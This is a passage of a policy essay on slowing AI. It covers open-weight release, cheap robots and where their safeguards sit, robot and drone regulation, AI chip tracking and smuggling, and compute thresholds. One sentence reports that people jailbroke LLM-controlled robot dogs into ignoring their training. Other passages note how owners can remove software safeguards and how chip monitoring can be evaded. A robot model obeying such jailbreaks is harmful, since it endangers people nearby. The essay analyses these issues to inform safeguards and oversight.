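Some people think open release would slow frontier AI development by making it less profitable. On the day Amodei called for a slowdown, Gold (2026) asked him in *An open letter to Dario* to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow AI at the companies' expense, without the regulatory capture he expects from other rules. He does not explain the economics in the letter, but if anyone can host a model, competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, and the developer cannot earn back what it spent on training.

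Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an equally good open model appears. With a lead of eight months, the company makes $1 billion. With a lead of four months it loses $1 billion, and with no lead it loses all $3 billion.

Open models put pressure on the leaders. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a general comparison of text models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think the latest open models can do many of the tasks that took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026).

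So far this has not visibly slowed anyone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest data-centre companies would spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. It also estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Companies that cannot meet demand have less to fear from cheap competitors. The spending figures are indirect evidence, because the data centres can also run open models. A company with a short lead may also hurry. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) argued that the small lead of frontier models puts companies under pressure to keep developing better ones.

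Gold's law would go much further than today's competition by eliminating the lead, and it could well cut investment. But it exempts models that companies use only internally. A leader could keep its best model private, use it to build the next one, and sell the software or drugs it helped to make. Whenever a company released a frontier model, rivals in every country and anyone who wanted to misuse it would get the weights the same day. Defenders would lose the months of warning they have now. Congress could repeal the law if it didn't slow the leaders, but nobody could recall the weights that had already been released.

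## Cheap robots and the rules that cover them

A downloaded model needs a body to move things in the physical world. A robot has three main parts, which people can buy or download separately. The body consists of the frame, battery, sensors and actuators (the motorised joints that move the limbs). An onboard computer runs the software. The control model is the AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

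### What each part costs

Robot hardware has become much cheaper. Unitree, a Chinese company that dominates the market for cheap walking robots, sold its first robot dog for $45,000 in 2018, according to *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026). In 2021, its Go1 started at $2,700. The current Go2 starts at between $1,600 and $2,800, so nearly all of the price drop happened before 2022.

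Humanoid robots are getting cheaper too. In July 2025 Unitree had just announced the R1 at $5,900, while its G1 started at $16,000 and its H1 at $90,000 (SVC Online, *Unitree Introducing*). A year later Unitree listed a simpler version, the R1 AIR, at $4,900. It is 1.23 metres tall and weighs about 27 kg. The child-sized Bumi, from the Beijing startup Noetix, cost about $1,400 at its launch in October 2025 (Fankhauser, 2026, *Noetix Bumi Review*). Unitree also sells a torso with two arms on a fixed or wheeled base, which started at $3,930 in April 2026 (CnTechPost, 2026, *Unitree releases dual-arm humanoid robot starting at $3,930*). Prices still vary widely, and Gonzales (2026), in *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?*, found a full-body humanoid listed at $100,000.

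Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the parts of Unitree's G1 humanoid cost $8,976. Actuators make up 50% to 70% of a humanoid's parts cost, which would be roughly $4,500 to $6,300 for a G1. Unitree designs its own motors and gearboxes. About 200 other Chinese companies make humanoids, and they share suppliers that grew by serving drone and electric car makers. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, but many workshops can cut a simple gearbox, and most humanoid parts have other uses.

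Hobbyists can also build robots from published designs. Berkeley Humanoid Lite, from the University of California, is a small humanoid with 3D-printed gearboxes that its designers intended to cost under $5,000 to build. The SO-101 is a simple robot arm promoted by the AI company Hugging Face. Its parts cost a little over $100 in 2025.

The onboard computer usually costs less than the body. The standard R1 has an ordinary eight-core processor, and the developer version can take a more powerful module such as Nvidia's Orin. Nvidia launched a small Orin kit at $249 in December 2024 and a much faster one, Thor, at $3,499 in August 2025, though the memory shortage has since raised computer prices. A robot can also send its camera images to a desktop computer over Wi-Fi if it can work with the delay.

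The model that controls a robot may be free. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that produce movements by predicting the next token, much as a language model produces text. Several of these models, including OpenVLA, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T N1, have downloadable weights. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, which take up about 14 GB and fit easily on a gaming card.

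A hobbyist can build a walking robot with a downloaded control model for well under $10,000, but getting it to do something useful is much harder.

### What cheap parts do not buy

The two cheaper versions of the R1 have no working hands. Unitree offers hands as an option on the developer version and says an arm can carry about 2 kg. Hands are difficult to build because they need many small joints in little space and the robot has to sense how hard it is gripping.

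Cheap robots also overheat. A robot joint can use a small motor with a gearbox that multiplies its twisting force 100 times or more, or a large motor with a gearbox that multiplies it less than 20 times. Unitree chose the second design, which can be up to 80% cheaper. The motor then has to supply more of the force itself, which takes more current. The heat in its windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat.

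The first Unitree G1 humanoids could hold 2 kg at arm's length for only a few seconds, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. With bent arms, they lasted two or three minutes and then needed about half an hour to recover. Unitree has since improved the motors, and a G1 can now carry 5 kg with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes before it has to cool for 5 to 10 minutes. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that up to 250 Unitree humanoids went into industrial pilots or regular use in 2025, mostly to move light boxes. People steered most of them by remote control.

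The shortage of training data may last longest. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move and how hard they press. Developers collect this data by steering robots through a task repeatedly, and they share some of it. They can also train a model in a simulation, where a robot can fall over a million times without being damaged. But simulated friction and lighting never quite match the real world, a problem researchers call the reality gap, so a model that works in the simulator may fail in a kitchen.

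For now, these weaknesses limit the damage a cheap robot can do by itself. But they are a poor substitute for safeguards, because manufacturers are working hard to remove them and a remote operator makes up for much of what the control model lacks.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Asimov put all his safeguards in the robot's brain, but engineers who build real robots spread them over several layers. An owner who changes the software therefore removes only some of them.

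The most basic safeguard is the robot's body. A light robot with weak motors and padded edges can't hit anyone very hard, whatever software it runs.

The next safeguard is the emergency stop, a button that cuts power to the motors without going through the main computer. Certified stops have duplicate circuits, so a single broken wire cannot disable them. This works well for an arm bolted to a factory floor, but a humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power. A 29 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.6 metres up releases up to 170 joules when it falls, about the same as a 17 kg weight dropped from a metre. Designers can have the robot sit down before the power goes off, but then the stop depends on software again. The button is also no help against an owner who wants the robot to hurt someone.

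Manufacturers can limit speed and force in the motor controllers, the small circuits that drive each joint. If the control model commands a dangerous movement, the controller carries out a slower one.

A supervising program checks each command against what is happening around the robot. One well-studied method, the control barrier function, makes the robot slow down as it gets closer to a limit. In a simple case, if *d* is the distance to the nearest person and *d*₀ is the smallest distance allowed, the program holds the speed of approach *v* to

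*v* ≤ *k*(*d* − *d*₀)

Suppose *k* is 1 per second and *d*₀ is half a metre. The robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres a second when it is two metres away and half a metre a second when it is one metre away. At half a metre it has to stop. Engineers can prove that a robot following this rule never gets too close if it measures *d* correctly, the person stands still and the brakes respond in time.

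The top layer is the closest to Asimov's Laws. Developers write rules in ordinary language and train the control model to follow them, or have a second model check each plan against them. These rules can cover dangers that a force limit would miss, such as leaving a full glass on a sloping table, but they are also the easiest to get around. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which people jailbroke robots controlled by language models, including commercially available robot dogs, by wording requests so that the model ignored its training.

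| Safeguard | If the owner replaces the control model | If the owner can change all the software |
|---|---|---|
| Light body, weak motors | Survives | Survives |
| Hard-wired emergency stop | Survives | Survives unless the owner rewires it |
| Speed and force limits in motor controllers | Usually survive | Lost if the owner can rewrite the controllers |
| Supervising program | Survives if it runs separately and commands must pass through it | Lost |
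| Written rules in the control model | Lost | Lost |

Safeguards that depend on understanding the situation are software, so an owner can delete them. The ones that last are crude, such as an emergency stop, which responds in the same way whether the robot is attacking someone or helping them.

Manufacturers can lock a robot's software, but these locks can fail. Unitree lets owners program only the developer version of the R1. Beyond that, it only asks customers not to make dangerous modifications. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over Unitree robots. An owner could use a similar flaw to unlock their own robot.

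### Why AI-based perception is hard to certify

The supervising program has to detect where people are, which is fairly easy in a factory. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and the robot slows down for a forklift just as it would for a person. Engineers can list the ways the scanner might break and calculate how often each will happen.

A home robot has to touch some things and avoid others, so it must recognise what it sees, which currently requires a trained model. Nobody can list all the ways such a model might fail. It may recognise people standing up in good light but miss a child under a blanket, even when every component is working.

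Testing can't easily fill the gap. Standards for industrial robots commonly expect a safety circuit to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Suppose a manufacturer wanted to show by testing alone that its perception model was that reliable. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of *λ* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ*, the manufacturer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

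*T* ≥ ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

With *λ* at one in a million, the robots have to run for three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot would take about 340 years, and a thousand robots running day and night would take four months. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours. The result would apply only to that version of the model, in homes like the ones in the test. After an update, the manufacturer would have to start again or find some other argument that the new version was no worse.

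Perlo and colleagues point out that robots which keep learning after their sale make this worse, since the machine in use is no longer the one that passed. A manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by using AI to control how the robot does a task and a simple certified sensor to make it stop. That suits a warehouse robot, but a robot that helps someone out of bed can't stop whenever a person comes near. A certified scanner can also cost as much as a cheap robot.

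### Who can require a safeguard

The European Union has the most direct power. Its Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service in the EU. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). An independent body must check the design of machines in some high-risk categories, including those whose safety functions depend on self-evolving machine learning.

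The EU's rules for AI in machines are not finished. The AI Act was going to impose its own technical duties on these machines, and manufacturers might have had to go through two separate assessments. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, the European Commission will instead write those duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. There are no agreed AI standards under the regulation yet, so for the regulation's first year and a half, manufacturers will have to meet general safety requirements with little detailed guidance on how an AI system can do so.

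Most of the engineering detail is in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people. Neither was written for cheap walking humanoids, and ISO has been working on a separate standard for robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

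Insurers can impose conditions too. A warehouse that can't get cover for uncertified robots probably won't use them, even if the law allows it. But insurers set prices from records of past claims, and there are few for humanoids, while hobbyists can use robots without an insurer's approval.

The United States has no general robot law. Different agencies are responsible for workplaces, consumer products, cars and medical devices. The law professor Ryan Calo argued in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 Brookings paper, that these agencies kept meeting the same problems without the expertise to solve them. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves, the road safety regulator could not analyze the software and had to ask NASA for help. Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic braking,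 and the state had to repeal it. The states whose rules for delivery robots left out Boston Dynamics' walking robot made the opposite mistake by defining the robots too narrowly.

Calo proposed a federal commission that would advise governments and courts on robots but, at least at first, would not make rules. It would have much less power than the governing body that supporters of pacing have in mind, and it would not have stopped anyone from building anything. It would be valuable because it would help other agencies write rules that fit the machines. Calo also thought it could look at robots as a group. A law about drones with cameras, for example, often doesn't cover a wall-climbing robot that has one. Congress has not created the commission, but most of its work would still be useful.

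### Robots that people build for themselves

On paper, EU law covers homemade robots, contrary to what the objection from cheap hardware assumes. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Someone who assembles a humanoid in a garage therefore has a manufacturer's duties, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for machines specially built for temporary use in research laboratories.

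Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a hobbyist who builds a robot from parts has to meet the safety requirements, but one who buys the same robot and replaces its control model does not. The regulation counts a digital change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection. A company that makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer, but Article 18, which Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* quotes, exempts non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use. Hobbyists who replace the model are likely to be far more common than those who build from parts, and replacing it removes the safeguards that depend on understanding the situation.

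American law is looser and doesn't require a licence to build a robot at home. The consumer safety regulator covers products that people distribute, and the workplace regulator covers employers. A builder whose robot injures someone can still face a lawsuit or a criminal charge, which gives careful people a reason to build safely.

Enforcement is the weak point of the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. Inspectors check workplaces and products on sale, so the objectors are right on the narrow point that inspectors would rarely learn about a robot in a garage until it hurt someone.

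### The American listing of foreign-made robots

The strictest American rule on robots came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The agency may not approve equipment on its "Covered List", which national security officials have judged to pose an unacceptable risk. In a notice on 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list, except those that the Department of War exempts.

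The broad definition covers machines that move over the ground at a distance from their operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock, and have a sensor, a network connection and software that controls them. Humanoids, robot dogs and delivery robots qualify. So do many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, as K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices and connected cars, among other things.

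According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Actuators make up 50% to 70% of the parts cost of a humanoid, so humanoids assembled in Ohio with Chinese actuators would still count as foreign-produced.

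The listing applies only to new models. The FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet that people can keep the robots they own, shops can keep importing and selling models it has already approved, and federal government purchases are unaffected. Unitree told investors that its main current products remain authorised but that future ones may be unable to enter the American market, according to Ma (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Companies can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028, but they must commit to moving production to the United States.

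Officials gave two reasons: dependence on foreign suppliers and the danger of hacking. There is good evidence for the hacking danger. A flaw discovered in early 2026 gave outsiders access to thousands of home robots (reportedly as many as 7,000), including their cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes. The attack on Unitree robots in September 2025 could also search for other robots nearby, so an infection might spread from one humanoid to the next.

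These incidents weaken one reason for worrying less about robots than about models, which is that someone has to build each robot. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular robot can take control of thousands that other people have already bought. A homemade robot with its own software is hard for a regulator to find, but it is only one robot. The largest danger may come from connected robots that companies sell in large numbers, and a regulator can find those companies.

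The listing deals with this danger only indirectly, because it sorts robots by where companies make them and ignores how they behave. It includes a Japanese robot that meets every ISO standard but not an American robot with careless software and no emergency stop. The FCC allows makers of approved foreign robots to issue many security updates, at least until 2029, but not to change the hardware without a waiver. A manufacturer might therefore need a waiver to fit a better emergency stop. The agency granted its first such waiver in October, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Covered List Roundup*.

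The listing also does little about people who build their own robots. It doesn't cover actuators or batteries sold separately. Under a long-standing FCC rule, people can build up to five devices for personal use without the agency's approval, as long as they don't use a kit or market the devices. But the agency has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that a company can import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. If it goes ahead, American laboratories may find it harder to study the robots that most of the world is buying.

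### What happened with drones

Consumer drones went through the same fall in price about ten years earlier, and governments have had time to try several rules. In 2013 a hobbyist might spend $1,200 on parts and dozens of hours assembling a drone that could carry a camera. That January the Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom, ready to fly, for $679. By 2016 or 2017 DJI had about 70% of the world market for consumer drones, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

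Large-scale manufacturing made drones cheap, and the low price drew customers towards one company. Building drones at home became a minority interest because buying one was cheaper and easier. Robots may go the same way, although the objection implies that cheap hardware will scatter production among people nobody can find. The R1 AIR already sells for about the target price of the parts for a Berkeley Humanoid Lite.

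DJI sold so many drones that a limit in its software applied to most of those in use. For about a decade, its software used satellite positioning to block takeoff in places such as the areas around major airports, unless the pilot got the drone unlocked. American law did not require this. In January 2025 DJI replaced the block in the United States with a warning that the pilot can dismiss. It argued that pilots were responsible for where they flew and that the authorities now had other ways to enforce the rules. A few days earlier, a small DJI drone had hit an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and made a hole in its wing.

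The built-in limit had never been complete. Even before DJI removed it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was receiving over 100 reports a month of drones near airports. Some of those reports were probably mistaken, and nobody knows how many more there would have been without the limit. The limit ended because DJI made a business decision that no law prevented, not because of cheap parts or rebellious hobbyists.

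The rules put the burden on pilots. Since 2015 the FAA has required owners to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams, apart from a gap in 2017 after a court struck down the rule for hobbyists. Around a million drones are registered. This figure doesn't measure compliance, because it leaves out owners who never registered, and a hobbyist needs only one registration for any number of drones. Since March 2024 the FAA has also enforced Remote ID, which requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position, along with the position of its pilot or takeoff point. Someone who builds a drone at home can attach a separate transmitter, or fly without one at an approved site.

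Remote ID, the radio signal that serves as a drone's number plate, helps only if someone reads it. In 2024 congressional auditors found that many police forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. A person who means harm can also leave the transmitter off. In Ukraine, factories and volunteers have built millions of small attack drones, largely from commercial parts, and a registration scheme would have no effect on them.

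In December 2025 the United States restricted drones according to where they were made, as it later did with robots. *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* describes the FCC's listing of foreign drones. The listing includes critical components as well as complete drones, which makes it harder for people to build their own. Drones that the FCC had already approved stayed on sale, but by the following summer it was proposing to stop further imports of those it considered "military-grade", according to Pillsbury (2026).

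The drone case suggests that the objection applies to determined people but not to most robot owners. Most people don't modify the drones they buy or the software that runs them. If a few large manufacturers install a safeguard, it will reach nearly all of these owners, but unless a law requires it, it will last only as long as the manufacturers choose to keep it. DJI could remove its no-fly limits with a software update, whereas a hard-wired emergency stop would at least have stayed in the machines it had already sold.

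## Tracking and restricting AI chips

DJI's no-fly limits reached most drones because DJI made most of them. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, and people can't make these chips at home. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Barnett notes that only a handful of suppliers make the fast memory these chips need, and that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. China makes its own AI chips, but with less advanced equipment.

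*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. A large training run needs buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. A government can withhold a chip from someone, which is hard to do with an idea. And people can count chips and operations, so regulators can set numerical thresholds. Most AI chips also end up in a few large data centres, where inspectors could find them.

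### From the factory to the data centre

In *Part III*, the last of three reports on chips with built-in guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose registering chip factories and some of their machines. Inspectors would visit at random to check that no production line was making unregistered AI chips. For chips already on the market, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records. They expect it to find most of these chips easily, because a few multinational companies own most of them and already have to keep records for export control.

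The next check comes when a chip is exported. The exporter may need a licence, and to get one it has to tell the government who is buying the chip and why. But as Ansari points out, export controls depend on officials being able to detect resales through a third country, and the controls don't give them a way to do that.

Location verification is meant to fill this gap. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after *t* seconds can be no farther away than

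*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. Suppose a company has a licence for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and the server is in Singapore, about 300 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. A chip in Shanghai, 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the key. It also shows only where a chip is, while American lawmakers worry about Chinese companies that use restricted chips in other countries over the internet, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

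To learn what a chip is doing, a government could start with the cloud companies that rent chips out. They already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Researchers have trained programs on such records to recognise AI training, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if large training runs are rare. Suppose one job in 100 is a large training run, and a program misses 5% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 training runs and 495 of the others, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work, and a customer can also divide a job among several cloud companies.

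Chips could instead count their own operations. In one design Ansari describes, up to 10,000 tiny circuits spread across a chip would stop it from working once its owner had used up a licensed allowance. The circuits would use less than 1% of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter, and that the meter would take another four years to become widespread.

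Inspectors can check registered chips in person without looking at every one. If 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing, inspectors who look for 60 of them chosen at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding that at least one is gone. This works only at sites that inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies have to find secret data centres, which they can do by looking for unexplained buildings on satellite images or for the heat that thousands of chips give off.

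### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chip companies at first responded with products just inside the limits. Aarne and Petrie think that a revision in October 2023 mostly ended this, and that widespread smuggling replaced it.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules to allow case-by-case licences for sales of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

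Nvidia denied for years that smugglers were getting its best chips into China, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed they were. According to his account in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, in June 2025 after discovering that the company did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said that Nvidia follows the export rules but cannot control where its chips go after it sells them.

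Other evidence comes from prosecutors and customs records. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by this much. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had probably acquired restricted chips directly.

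Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024. Part of its evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warned that these claims were probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one H100) by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Indictments and news reports document nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents.

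Many chips have therefore evaded the controls. The controls have probably still helped preserve the roughly ninefold American lead in compute. But smuggled chips are the worst kind for safety, because their owners have a strong reason to hide them from future inspectors too.

### Three chip bills

Congress is close to tightening controls on AI chips. Negotiators released the final text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and it contains three bills on chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The text was due to go to a House committee the next day, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every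 year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it targets | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of chips | No Blackwell-class chips for China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months; Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Chips already abroad | Commerce Department must require location tracking or inventory checks |
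| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines | Limits on selling and servicing equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; allies get 150 days to align their own rules |

The AI OVERWATCH Act also addresses remote use. Before licensing exports of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not help unauthorised people use the chips remotely, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

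The Chip Security Act is the most important measure for tracking chips. It would let the Commerce Department choose among inspections, written statements from companies and signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later behaviour supports his account. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

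The bill could still produce weak checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections, although inspectors need to arrive unannounced. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose the first requirements. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about surprise is sound, since an owner who knows the inspection date can borrow chips to replace missing ones.

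All three bills aim to keep China behind, and none would limit what an American company does with its own chips. The Chip Security Act would track only chips abroad, while most of the compute that a pacing law would need to measure is in the United States. The MATCH Act might have mixed effects. Barnett supports controls on chipmaking machines because they keep production in a few places that governments can watch. But such controls also give China a stronger reason to develop its own machines, and if it succeeds, it will create a second supply chain that American rules can't reach. In July, Beijing objected to the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

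### A training run on gaming cards

Once a government knows where the chips are, it has to decide which uses need supervision. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari points out that such rules have relied on developers' own figures.

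A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is far beyond what one person could reach with gaming cards. If a top card does about 8 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, the time it needs is

10²⁶ / (8 × 10¹³) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds

or some 40,000 years. A developer who wanted to finish in one year would need 40,000 cards. At November's price of $6,730 for an RTX 5090 they would cost about $270 million, and at 575 watts each they would draw 23 megawatts. Someone would notice.

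If methods become a thousand times more efficient, the same model would take 10²³ FLOP, and 40 cards could train it in a year. Together, the cards would cost about $270,000 and draw 23 kilowatts, about as much as eight electric ovens. A rule that still applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover this run, which would use a thousandth of that compute.

Like a compute cap, the threshold therefore has to keep falling. The table uses the central estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, and assumes that the cards do not change.

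| Years from now | Compute for the same model | Cards needed for a one-year run | Cost of the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 40,000 | $270 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6,600 | $44 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | $7.4 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 180 | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 31 | $210,000 |

Some experts want to raise the threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one to 10²⁶, because the compute in frontier training runs has doubled about every six months and a fixed number covers more developers each year. Both positions make sense because they address different worries. The threshold has to rise with the frontier if the rule is meant only for the handful of leading developers, but it has to fall if the rule is meant to stop anybody from training a model that could help build a biological weapon. A rule with a falling threshold becomes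 more intrusive every year, and by the fourth year in the table, a regulator would have to watch university laboratories and small start-ups.

### Memory, networking and distributed training

The calculation covers only arithmetic, so it overstates what the 40 cards can do. During training, each parameter commonly takes up about 16 bytes of memory, because the computer stores the parameter's recent adjustments as well as its value. Forty cards with 32 GB each have 1,280 GB in total, enough for at most 80 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 cards for memory alone. Programmers can move some of the data to slower memory, but training then takes longer.

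The cards also have to combine their results after every step. With 80 billion parameters at two bytes each, they exchange roughly 160 GB per step. This takes about three seconds over a fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second, but over three and a half hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Over 100,000 steps, communication alone would take about 40 years on the home connection. This is why large training runs happen in data centres, and why a threshold can include a cluster's memory and network speed as well as its chips.

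Distributed training weakens this protection. In some published methods, the machines at each site train independently for hundreds of steps before sharing what they have learned. Sharing only every 500 steps would cut the 40 years of communication to a month. This usually makes training somewhat less efficient, and each site must still hold a whole copy of the model. Barnett therefore suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough. If it were not, governments could lower the permitted size of these clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but either would mean monitoring many more people.

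Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a frontier model across many home computers. A more realistic worry is that someone will train one across a few dozen medium-sized clusters, each just small enough to fall outside the rules.

### *The Closing Window*

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives the fullest account of how chip control could fail. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. His paper argues only for keeping that option open, not for a halt now.

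He assumes an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold. Governments would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and factories would send new chips only to these centres. Governments would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, including work on better algorithms and distributed training. People could go on using existing models. Each country would let others check that it was complying.

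Barnett then describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option, in four groups, and judges how easily they could undo each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | People defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Distributed training; restrictions on research fail | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and gains from longer inference |
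| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; international relations change | |

Everything in the last column is knowledge or software, which people can copy. Losing track of chips is less permanent, because chips wear out and a determined government might still find them. The groups also affect one another. For example, if a country has lost track of its chips, each improvement in algorithms lets the missing chips do more.

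The restrictions on research are the most drastic part of the plan. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some of them to hold AI back for more than a few months, and that officials might have to interview researchers regularly about their work. A government that wanted to slow AI for only a year could do without many of these restrictions, but its threshold would become less effective over that time.

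Barnett wants governments to act early because he cannot identify a point of no return. This argument is reasonable for cheap measures, such as recording who owns large clusters. It is weaker for expensive ones, because the same uncertainty would justify acting at any date and is no guide to how much a government should spend. His ratings of what is reversible are also based on judgement rather than measurement.

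### How rivals could check on each other

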